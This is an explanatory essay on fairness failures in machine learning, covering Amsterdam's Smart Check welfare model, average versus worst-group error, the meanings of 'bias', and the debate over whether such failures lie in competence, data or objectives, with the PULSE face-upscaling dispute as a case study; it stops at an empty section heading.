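# Do good intentions excuse a model that fails on some groups? The technical-competence view of fairness failures

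## Training data, test data and errors that fall on one group

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated systems treat different groups of people. It often examines machine-learning systems that work well for most people but badly for one subgroup, such as women, migrants or darker-skinned women. Often the makers of such a system meant no harm and took some care. Whether that excuses them depends partly on what kind of failure it is, and people disagree about that.

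In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a system named Smart Check to pick out welfare applications likely to contain serious errors, so that investigators could look at those and leave other applicants alone. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, the city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out gender, nationality and age, and also tried to avoid facts like postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

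In May 2022 the team tested the first version. It wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality at almost double the rate for people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. The team then changed how much weight it gave different past cases in training, after which Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city then piloted the system on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's page about the investigation.

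### Fitting a model and testing it

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts from examples with known answers: in Amsterdam, an application together with what investigators found. A quantity known as the loss measures how far the model's output lies from the recorded answer, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as small as possible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the standard form, which amounts to choosing the parameters θ that minimise

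(1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Here n is the number of examples, x is the inputs for each example, y is its recorded answer and ℓ is the loss. The average weights every example equally, regardless of group, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight.

A low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a model works, because the procedure chose the parameters to suit those very examples, accidents included. Developers therefore judge a model on out-of-sample data, meaning cases that they did not use to build it. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, uses the statistician's term "optimism" for the gap between the training error and the true out-of-sample error. When squared distance measures the error, the expected gap is

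optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

where ŷ is the model's output for a training example and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together. The more closely the outputs follow the recorded answers, noise and all, the more the training error understates the real one. For a fresh, unrelated case the covariance is zero.

In the easiest out-of-sample test, developers split their examples at random, fit the model on one part and measure its error on the other, held-out part. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it catches much less if the two parts resemble each other more than either resembles the outside world. Malik cites research on recognising people's physical activities, where accuracy fell from over 95% to about 78% once researchers kept all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split. Malik also ran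 a simulation that fitted a curve to 100 points whose random disturbances were correlated with one another and with those in the held-out set. The average squared error was 0.396 on the training data, 0.607 on the held-out data and 1.606 on a new draw, so the held-out error was well under half of the true error.

A harder test uses data from another place or time, such as a different hospital or next year's applicants. It can expose distribution shift, a difference between the population a model was built on and the population it is used on. The review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* describes a model for predicting acute kidney injury, built on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model scored 92.1% on a common measure of how well a model ranks people who will fall ill above those who will not. But 93.6% of the patients were men,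 and models trained on the same records did worse in female populations. A random held-out sample of such records would also be about 94% male, so the overall score would almost entirely reflect performance on men.

Only real use tests a model on the cases it has to handle, under changing conditions. Malik's main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from Google searches. Its developers held out whole blocks of time for testing, which Malik regards as the correct procedure, but the system still failed in use. It relied on a strong correlation between flu and other winter events, and the data included no period in which that correlation did not hold.

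In real use, results also depend on the people who act on a model's output. Malik reports that judges in Virginia followed a risk-assessment tool's scores a bit less than half the time, and tended to be more lenient than the tool towards young defendants. No held-out test of the tool could have measured how judges would respond to it. Amsterdam's pilot tested this kind of real use. In its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city promised to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

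### Average error and worst-group error

Distribution shift is only part of the problem. A model can fail a group on the held-out slice itself, with no shift at all, and the failure can go unnoticed because the figure that developers report is an average. If group g makes up a share p of the population and has an error rate e, then

average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

worst-group error = the largest of e₁, e₂, …, eₖ

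Take a population of 1,000 people in two groups:

| Group | People | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 3% | 27 |
| Second | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 5.7% | 57 |

More than half of the errors fall on the second group, a tenth of the population, even though the average error rate of 5.7% looks respectable. Members of that group are ten times as likely as the others to experience an error. The average also gives developers little reason to focus on them, because cutting the first group's error rate from 3% to 2% lowers the average by 0.9 points, as much as cutting the second group's from 30% to 21%.

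Average error depends on the mix of people as well as on the model. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows a common convention of weighting each group by its share of the training data. If the two groups in the table swapped sizes, the same model's average error would be 27.3%, while its worst-group error would stay at 30%. Sagawa and colleagues point out that if only the mix of groups changes, the average error can't exceed the worst group's error, and would equal it in a population made up entirely of that group. Worst-group error is therefore a useful ceiling, but only while the people within each group stay the same. In the 2025 paper's experiments, two established training methods lost much of their accuracy when the cases inside a group changed.

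Sagawa and colleagues also measured how far average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can diverge when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard model classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. A second model, which sorted celebrity portraits by hair colour, scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Both had classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so the gap did not appear in the training results. Even if the first model had misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land, its average training accuracy would have fallen by only about 1.2 percentage points.

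The pattern in the artificial bird pictures also appears in medicine. *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, a news article from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science (IMES), describes chest X-ray models that did well overall on held-out images. However, most of them had gaps in accuracy between men and women, and between white and Black patients.

A single error rate can also hide the difference between two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a model wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. The harmful error for a welfare applicant is the false positive, which brings an investigation, while for a patient it is usually the false negative, which can delay treatment. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language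 foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a chest X-ray model that matched or beat certified radiologists on several conditions. The model wrongly classified women and Black patients as healthy more often than others, and Black women more often still. On a Spanish dataset, its false negative rate for one finding differed by 24.1 percentage points between women and men. Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms that investigated Smart Check, notes that the same model can count as fair on one measure of performance and unfair on another.

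### The senses of "bias"

Much of the disagreement over such cases comes from the word "bias", which has at least two meanings. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs from the truth on average over many repetitions. Calling an estimate biased in this sense is not a moral criticism. In ordinary speech, bias is unfair treatment of people.

Statistical bias and unfairness can occur separately. An estimate that runs slightly high for everybody is statistically biased but may wrong nobody. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes a case of unfairness that involved no estimation error. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers at first. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks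 for lessons.

Researchers also use "biased" more loosely, for any model whose performance differs between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, consider the term overloaded and speak of performance disparities instead. They also found that the usual summary measures of these disparities are statistically biased and exaggerate the gaps, because chance pushes the measured error rates of small groups apart even when the true rates are equal. In the table above, 30 errors among 100 people are compatible with a true error rate from about 21% to 39%. The exaggeration grows as analysts divide people into smaller groups. In one widely used income dataset, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members. A worst-group figure picked from many tiny groups will therefore tend to look worse than the true figure.

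For bias in the moral sense, the classic scheme comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They count a system as unfairly discriminating if it denies people a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. They then sort such bias by its source:

- Preexisting bias exists independently of the system and usually before it, either in society at large or in the people who design the system. It may be conscious or unconscious.
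- Technical bias comes from the design itself. Examples are a screen too small to show every option, a faulty use of random numbers, or a crude formal stand-in for a complex concept.
- Emergent bias appears once people use the system, typically some time after the design is complete. Written instructions given to people who cannot read are one example.

Some real cases fit under more than one heading. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to help a city direct road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. One could attribute this to existing inequality, to a design that depended on particular phones, or to a mismatch between the expected and actual users.

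Smart Check is also hard to classify. Sennay Ghebreab, scientific director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on past investigations would reproduce historic biases, which would be preexisting bias. But when the city checked its human caseworkers, it found that they more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women, the reverse of the first model's pattern. The first model's errors were therefore not simply a copy of the caseworkers' mistakes.

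Stinson adds that where a bias is located and who is responsible for it are separate questions. A dataset can be skewed even if the people who gathered it did nothing irresponsible, and a programmer's good intentions are little evidence of whether the model is biased. Three positions on such failures recur in the debate. On the technical-competence view, a system that fails on a subgroup it is meant to serve is a failed system, whatever its makers intended. On the specification-and-data view, the fault lies in the data and the objective, because the model did what they called for. On the social-bias view, which groups a system fails, and what counts as failure, reflect social arrangements that engineering alone cannot settle.

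## The argument that a system failing on a group is simply a failed system

The technical-competence view starts from the ordinary way of judging a product. A product has a job, and people find out whether it does the job by looking at how it performs. For a system that fails one group, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A developer or deployer offers a system for use on some population.
2. The subgroup belongs to that population.
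3. The system does not do its job for the subgroup.
4. So the system does not do its job, whatever its makers' motives were.

The conclusion is only that the system has failed. People who accept all four steps still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame for the failure.

### A bug like other bugs

In July 2023 Rona Wang, a recent MIT graduate, uploaded a picture of herself to the image tool Playground AI and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". According to The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’* (2023), the tool returned a nearly identical picture in which Wang, who is Asian-American, had a lighter complexion and blue eyes. Wang said she didn't want to jump to the conclusion that the AI was racist.

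In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, Dan Luu (2024) argues that explaining a system's mistake does not show that the system works. He was responding to the many people online who denied that anything had gone wrong because, they argued, most professional stock photos show white people, so a request for a professional photo naturally produces a white person. Luu compares this to a customer who asks a mechanic's chatbot to book a tyre change and gets an oil change instead, because the chatbot turns every request into the most common kind of appointment. The popularity of oil changes would explain the mistake, but nobody would conclude that the chatbot worked. The chatbot would still be wrong if another garage's software made the opposite mistake, although some commenters defended Playground AI on the ground that other image models lean towards Asian faces. Luu still counts such behaviour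 as a fault, while accepting that it may be much harder to fix in a machine-learning system than in ordinary software, and perhaps impractical to fix.

The comparison also explains why this kind of bug affects minorities. A system that falls back on the most common case will work for everyone who fits that case, and its developers may never see it fail.

Luu thinks people hold AI to a looser standard than older software. In three Reddit threads about autocorrect, only 2 of 255 comments denied that wrong corrections were bugs, and the same person wrote both. In discussions of generative AI, it is not unusual for half of the commenters to deny that the errors are bugs. The count is informal. Luu's other examples show that the problem depends little on machine learning. Web forms reject the Vietnamese maiden name of Luu's mother as too short, and the compression format Brotli has a built-in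 dictionary weighted heavily towards English.

Yossi Kreinin, who has worked on machine learning and commented on Luu's essay, writes that whether one sees malice or virtue behind a system, "both can only come after competence". Kreinin argues that the makers of generative models control them too poorly to carry out either kind of agenda, and that attempts to slant the output have mostly produced comical side effects. If so, a maker's intentions are a poor guide to what the system will do to anyone.

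Kreinin allows that bias can enter later. Companies tend to fix bugs when the market or the government forces them to, so a group with little influence over either will wait longest for a fix. Motives can therefore affect how long a failure lasts even when they didn't cause it.

### Whether the subgroup was within the promised use

Two hours after Wang posted the pictures, Playground AI's founder, Suhail Doshi, replied that the company was "quite displeased" and hoped to solve the problem. But he also wrote that the tool didn't "support the use-case of AI photo avatars" and couldn't preserve the identity of a face. This is an objection to the first step of the argument. If the company never offered a portrait retoucher, Wang had asked the tool to do something it wasn't meant to do.

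Judging that reply requires knowing how to define what a system is supposed to do, and there is no agreed answer. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and finds fault with each. The first, fitness for the intended use, is helpful, but some intended uses are impossible. The second is whether the product lives up to the vendor's claims, but a vendor can make claims so weak that a product meeting them doesn't solve the buyer's problem. The third, meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system, is so broad that it covers most of AI ethics.

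Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that an artefact's specification and design set the standard for correct behaviour, and that problems arise when the function the designer intended differs from the purpose the user sees in it. Some of these differences are harmless. A factorial program takes whole numbers, and nobody would call it broken because it can't handle 2.5. But if the designer's specification always decided what counts as failure, a company could turn any failure into a success by narrowing the specification afterwards.

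Doshi's reply comes close to doing that. The tool accepted a photo of a face and a request to improve it, and returned a polished portrait. A user could reasonably take this as an offer to edit portraits, and Doshi stated the limit only after the failure. Similarly, under US consumer law, a product's design can count as a deceptive claim if it suggests a function the product lacks.

Many systems are used on people who never chose them and never saw any offer. Someone applying for welfare in Amsterdam had no say in whether Smart Check would score the application. Here the population in step 1 has to be everyone the deployer runs the system on. If a developer says that a system is unsuitable for some group and a deployer uses it on them anyway, the argument still holds, but the failure is the deployer's.

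### Whether the system does its job for the subgroup

When the Globe sent Doshi a list of questions, Doshi replied by asking whether a single roll of a 1 would prove that a die was biased towards 1. That is a fair point, because one picture is weak evidence of what a tool usually does. Luu therefore tried Wang's prompt on a profile photo of Luu's own face, which has distinctively Vietnamese features. Playground AI usually made the face white. When Luu used a photo taken with a summer tan, the face generally came out South Asian or African, and never Vietnamese. Another user, Rob Ricci, asked for LinkedIn pictures of professors in various fields, and in the first seven fields at most two of the 28 images showed someone who wasn't white.

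These trials were informal, but Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled one on three newer image editors in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*. They took 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor received 20 instructions per portrait, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner, and none asked for a change of race, gender or skin tone. The editors produced 5,040 results in total, and between 62% and 71% of each editor's results had lighter skin than the original. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black portraits and 44% for white ones. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of edits of Indian portraits and 1% of edits of white ones.

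AI models did most of the scoring. Human raters who checked a sample saw less lightening overall but also found that it differed by race. Because the study used a single portrait for each combination, it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size among real users.

The figures also weaken Doshi's defence. Every user gets the same warning that the tool can't preserve a face, but if the tool drifts towards a lighter face, a white user may get back something close to the original while an Asian or Black user gets back a different person. Seo and colleagues treat this as a failure of both reliability and fairness. They also found that part of it was easy to repair. In one editor, putting a description of the person's visible features before the instruction cut the race-change score by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black portraits, and by 0.06 for white ones.

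Unequal performance alone doesn't establish step 3. A model that errs on 1% of one group and 2% of another performs worse on the second group but may still be adequate for both. A model that errs on 30% of every group performs equally but is probably useless. The argument therefore needs a standard of adequate performance, which the four steps don't supply. Amsterdam faced this problem when its pilot still showed a bias against women, and someone had to decide how many wrongly flagged women were too many.

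### Function before ethics

Raji and colleagues make the most developed case for asking first whether a system works. They complain that much of the debate about AI ethics takes for granted that it does. Fairness research, for example, often looks for the best trade-off between accuracy and equality, which assumes that the system is accurate to begin with. If a product works, people can weigh its benefits against its harms. If it doesn't, the question is much simpler, and the product "does not deserve its spot on the market". Failure to function is also easier to measure than most ethical wrongs, which makes it harder for a company to dispute. Even so, deployers sometimes go ahead despite such failures, as New York's transit authority did with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

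"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines how systems fail, using a public database of over 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalists and others. It keeps the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. The paper tags each case with the element or cause that failed, then merges and regroups the tags over several rounds into four families.

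| Family | Kinds of failure | One of their cases |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Researchers claimed to infer criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | Idaho set disabled people's Medicaid limits with a formula built after discarding two-thirds of its records |
| Post-deployment failures | Lack of robustness; adversarial attack; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's face searches |
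| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | A start-up sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

The 283 cases show the variety of failures but can't be used to estimate how common they are. The database includes only things that went wrong and that somebody noticed, and the second filter then removed every case in which the technology worked as intended but still did harm.

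The families sort failures by where they arose, so a failure on a subgroup can belong to any of them. Outside researchers found that a sepsis model used at hundreds of US hospitals was poorly calibrated for other hospitals and discriminated against under-represented groups. Raji and colleagues class this as an implementation failure that probably resulted from too little testing. They class another case, which affected only foreigners, as a design failure. In 2015 a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken by international students in the UK. It classified 97% of all UK tests as suspicious and 58% as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.

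Raji and colleagues acknowledge social bias and say that some failures hit certain people harder: content moderation tools wrongly target minority groups, facial recognition fails on darker-skinned women, and a flawed algorithm for allocating hospital resources mostly affected Black and poorer patients. They also describe design decisions, such as whether to avoid false accusations or missed cheats, as value judgements. But they argue for asking whether a system works before asking whether it is fair. Proof that a system doesn't work strengthens a complaint of discrimination, because the deployer can no longer argue that accurate decisions required the unequal results.

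Their first family, tasks that can't be done, limits the comparison with bugs. A programmer could in principle fix a bug, but no amount of engineering will let a system read criminality from a face. Predictive policing is impossible for a more practical reason, because it would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and those records don't exist. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating "impossible AI", builds on this category and argues for refusing such systems instead of reforming them. If a system fails a group because its task can't be done, making its errors more equal across groups would still leave it useless.

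### The strict and the deflationary version

On the strict version of the technical-competence view, the makers of a system that has failed in the sense of the four steps have no excuse. Raji and colleagues lean this way when they say that a system without basic functionality should never have shipped. But the failure shows that the makers are to blame only if we also assume that whoever puts a system to use on people is responsible for making sure it works for them.

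There is some support for that premise in the history of engineering. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The hazards behind these disasters, which people often remember as freak accidents, were well known beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting on them. The paper concludes that how an organisation works is a primary concern of engineering. On that understanding, competence covers more than writing good code, and a company that builds an accurate model but ignores warnings about one group of users is incompetent.

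A failure that nobody foresaw is a harder case. Floridi and colleagues argue that software, considered as a design, can't fail to perform its function. When it seems to, the machine is carrying out a mistaken design, and the mistake belongs to the designers. This would support the strict version. But de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can’t Software Malfunction?* that this argument assumes a degree of control that software engineers no longer have. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people help create and run it, so it can perform badly without either a hardware failure or a design error. Their reply probably applies even more strongly to a trained model, whose parameters nobody writes by hand. If they are right, a system's failure is evidence that its makers were at fault but doesn't prove it.

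Laurence Tratt, another commenter on Luu's essay, once lived in a house with a name and no number, and some web forms rejected the address. Most developers live in cities, where houses have numbers, so it would often be unreasonable to expect them to notice the problem. Tratt asks when an organisation should have realised that it was encoding a bias. Luu answers that poor quality is the natural state of products, so any organisation without a solid process for catching biases should assume that it has many of them.

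The deflationary version accepts the same four steps but draws the opposite conclusion, that if the system is merely a flawed tool, the flaw should be repaired and nobody accused. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, argues this about face recognition in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022). He attributes most of the gap between groups to two technical causes. Developers had fewer minority faces to train on, and poor lighting and exposure produced worse photographs of people with darker skin. Both have technical remedies, and Baker cites falling error rates as proof that the remedies work.

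Baker also claims that moral language delays the repair. He argues that people don't expect a few technical tweaks to cure racism, so once they call a system racist, they stop looking for improvements and start banning it. By 2022 at least five US states had restricted government use of face recognition, IBM had dropped its research, and Microsoft and Amazon had suspended sales to the police. This is evidence that criticism shrank the market for the technology, but not that it slowed improvements in accuracy. A company might equally well improve a product because critics embarrassed it.

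Baker uses medicine to illustrate a calmer attitude. Many drugs work somewhat better in one sex than in the other, and nobody condemns them as sexist. Doctors ignore a small difference or adjust the dose. Even if a drug helps men but causes birth defects when taken by pregnant women, regulators treat it as a dangerous tool and control it with prescriptions and prominent warnings.

The analogy is a good one, but it justifies less leniency than Baker infers. Doctors can adjust a dose only because somebody has measured the drug's effect in women. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, are more like face recognition, because they can be less accurate on darker skin. In January 2025 the FDA, the US drug and medical device regulator, published draft guidance asking oximeter manufacturers to recruit more participants and gather clinical data across the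 whole range of skin pigmentation. It did so without accusing anyone of racism. A regulator can therefore treat a disparity as a purely technical defect and still expect the maker to find and fix it.

Describing a failure in calm, technical terms does not guarantee a quick repair either. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of breathing events that airflow measurements had identified. Scoring based on oximeter readings picked up roughly 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones. Such an undercount can make a patient's sleep apnea look milder than it is.

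Baker also holds that any remaining harm is easy to prevent, because a person can check the machine's match before acting on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* agrees with Baker about some of the causes and that procedures matter, but considers a human check insufficient by itself. The systems are often more accurate than people, and they err on hard cases, where the person checking may not be able to spot the mistake. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after a system matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, mostly of Black people. Baker would point out that nine is a small number beside the thousands of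 arrests police have made with the technology, but it includes only the errors that came to light.

### What a disclosed limit changes

One objection to this argument is that no system works for everyone. If the population is divided finely enough, some group will have bad results, if only by chance, so the argument would seem to condemn every system. Raji and colleagues concede that no model can handle every corner case. They criticize failures of basic function, and it would be hard to call women or Black patients a corner case. But many groups fall in between, such as people with a rare skin condition or speakers of a small dialect.

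If a developer honestly discloses that a system is unreliable for some group, the first step of the argument changes, because the developer is then offering the system for a smaller population. Harming pregnancies doesn't make a drug a failure if it carries a warning against use in pregnancy. Likewise, changing users' faces wouldn't make a portrait editor a failure if it told them in advance that this might happen.

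A disclosure helps only if it reaches the person who decides how to use the system. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, on members of the US Congress, and it falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. A disproportionate share of those falsely matched were people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, well above the default the testers had used. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise them was in manuals that users didn't read. At least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the setting.

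Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* reports that Medtronic, a dominant maker of pulse oximeters, agreed to give its hospital customers in California labels and brochures about possible flawed readings on darker skin. The FDA's draft guidance instead proposes a prominent label for devices that have demonstrated comparable performance across skin tones, along with a public list of them. A buyer could then treat a missing label as a reason for caution, whereas a missing warning might mean either that the device is accurate or that nobody has checked.

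Even a warning that everyone reads is of limited use if the deployer has no other method for the people it concerns. A nurse who distrusts an oximeter reading can order a blood test. A city that learns its fraud model is unreliable for women can't leave women out, because it has to process their applications. It must either judge them by some other method or stop using the model. If it keeps using the model on them, the developer can point to the warning, but the city is knowingly using a system that doesn't work on women.

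## The argument that the fault lies in the data and the specification

On the specification-and-data view, a learning procedure that has minimised the chosen error measure on the chosen examples has worked correctly, even if the resulting model fails one group badly. Whoever chose the examples or the error measure made the mistake.

The best argument for this view is that improving the learning procedure can make the failure worse. Suppose a firm trains a hiring model on its managers' past decisions, and the managers favoured men. A better procedure will copy that preference more closely. Only different records or a different target would help women, so the trouble is not a bug in the training.

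In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make this argument by distinguishing two algorithms that people often confuse. The "trainer" takes past cases and produces the "screener", which scores new applicants. Once people have chosen the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training procedure, the screener follows mechanically from those choices and can't add any bias. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that humans who learned from the same skewed records would probably form the same mistaken impressions.

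In a 2020 op-ed, Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor, went further and called algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias", comparing them to the formula y = ax + b, which can't be racist or sexist. *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, a reply on a statistics blog, grants that the formula has no prejudices but adds that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Domingos was defending the training algorithm's arithmetic, while most critics object to the screening model it produces.

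### The dispute over PULSE

On 20 June 2020, a Twitter user put a heavily pixelated picture of Barack Obama into an online demonstration of a tool named PULSE, which returned a sharp portrait of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can* (2020), pixelated pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced faces that looked white.

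*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, developed at Duke University. It can turn an image of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, producing 4,096 pixels for every one it receives. The original detail is gone, and a great many different faces would shrink to the same small picture. PULSE searches for one of them among the outputs of StyleGAN, a face generator that the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained on photographs from Flickr. It starts with a random face, shrinks it, measures how far the result is from the input picture, and adjusts the face to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps 100 times.

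Menon and colleagues counted an output as correct if it looked realistic and matched the input picture when shrunk, even if it didn't resemble the person in the original photograph. By that standard, a picture of a white man that shrinks to the same pixels as a photograph of Obama is correct.

The next day Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed the Flickr photographs, which mostly showed white people, and predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that one can't reduce the harms of machine learning to biased datasets. Her objection went well beyond the technical causes.

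The Gradient collected replies from other researchers, many of whom disputed the technical claim. Charles Isbell pointed out that learning algorithms are inherently more likely to learn some patterns than others, whatever the data. Maxim Raginsky wrote that researchers normally explain what a model learns by the interaction of its architecture, data, training algorithm and loss, and can't drop that explanation when the subject is bias. Yoav Goldberg added that a system can amplify a small bias in its data.

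LeCun answered that the original tweet hadn't said *only* when data is biased, and listed five causes of social bias in machine-learning systems:

1. the data, including how people collect and format it
2. the features, meaning the properties of the input that the model works with
3. the architecture of the model
4. the objective
5. how people deploy the system

LeCun still considered data the main cause in modern systems. Older systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand, whereas newer ones learn their features from raw inputs, which gives engineers fewer chances to introduce bias. LeCun thought the most efficient remedy was to show the model each category equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this was also an algorithmic choice. Isbell similarly argued that designers who give up shaping the features can pass on what they know only by finding perfect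 data, and that relying on such data is itself a design decision.

### What the PULSE authors and Klingemann found

Menon and colleagues at first wrote that PULSE had probably inherited the bias from StyleGAN's training data, though there might be other factors. They then added several checks to their paper but didn't retrain the generator on other faces, so the checks didn't test LeCun's prediction about Senegal.

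The team checked whether PULSE failed to find a match more often for some groups. They took 100 pictures per group from FairFace, a more balanced collection of faces, and ran the unchanged tool five times on each. It found a face that shrank correctly in 79.2% of runs for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 90.2% for Latino faces. White faces had the second-lowest success rate of the seven racial groups. The team concluded that this variation wasn't the main cause of the problem. The test has little bearing on the original complaint, because turning Obama into a white man would count as a success.

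The team also varied the region of StyleGAN's outputs that PULSE searched and tried more random starting points, but neither change seemed to have an effect. That left the generator itself as a possible cause, and they cited an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white, 13.8% Asian and 10.1% Black.

The artist Mario Klingemann came to a different conclusion. He used the same StyleGAN model and pixelated photo of Obama but a different search method, which started from various random points, and got more non-white faces. The Verge reported this as a sign that PULSE's way of selecting faces might be to blame.

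Neither side offers strong evidence about the search. Klingemann showed only a few images and warned against judging an algorithm by a few samples. Menon and colleagues gave no figures for their trial of random starts. Both explanations may be partly right, since StyleGAN seems to produce white faces most of the time and the search method can affect how often other faces appear. The generator may also have worsened the imbalance in its training photographs. Menon and colleagues note that generators of this type can neglect parts of their training data, a tendency known as mode collapse.

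### How the objective changes the answer

A small example shows why data alone doesn't determine what a model will do. Suppose that the true value is 0 for 80% of people and 1 for the other 20%, and that the model has no input that tells them apart, much as a pixelated picture may have lost the relevant detail. The model has to give everyone the same number, c. Its developer could choose any of three objectives:

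average squared error = 0.8c² + 0.2(1 − c)²

average absolute error = 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

worst-group squared error = the larger of c² and (1 − c)²

The slope of the first is 2c − 0.4, which is zero at c = 0.2, so the best answer is 0.2. The second rises steadily with c, so the best answer is 0. The third is smallest at c = 0.5, where the two groups' errors are equal.

| Objective | Best answer | Squared error for the 80% | Squared error for the 20% | Best answer if the groups swap sizes |
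|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Average absolute error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-group squared error | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Every row uses the same data, but the answers differ. The last column is a version of LeCun's Senegal experiment. With either of the average errors, swapping the sizes of the groups moves the answer towards the new majority, as LeCun predicted. With the worst-group error, the swap does not change the answer. Most systems minimise an average error, so LeCun's claim describes them well, but minimising an average is one of the choices their developers made.

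LeCun's remedy also works in this example. If developers give both groups equal weight, the squared error is smallest at 0.5, the same answer that the worst-group objective gives with the original data. Kareem Carr said in the dispute that one could adjust either the algorithm or the data, and that arguing over which was pointless. But balancing isn't always enough. With the absolute error and two equal groups, the average error is 0.5 for every c from 0 to 1, so no answer in that range is better than another under this objective.

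El Mahdi El Mhamdi had also argued, correctly, that the loss matters. He predicted that squared error would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might make more people look Black. In this example the reverse happens, because the minority has no effect on the result under absolute error, while under squared error the result is a fifth of the way towards the minority.

Menon and colleagues designed PULSE to always produce a single realistic face, rather than to minimise either error against the true portrait. They show that the squared error is smallest at an average of all the faces that fit the input, weighted by how common they are, which is a blur they wanted to avoid. A single face looked better, but a blur would at least have shown the user that the original face was uncertain.

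Even the worst-group objective doesn't give a good result here, since 0.5 is wrong for everyone. To serve both groups well, the model would need an input that distinguishes between them, so developers also have to choose the inputs carefully.

### Dividing a gap among its sources

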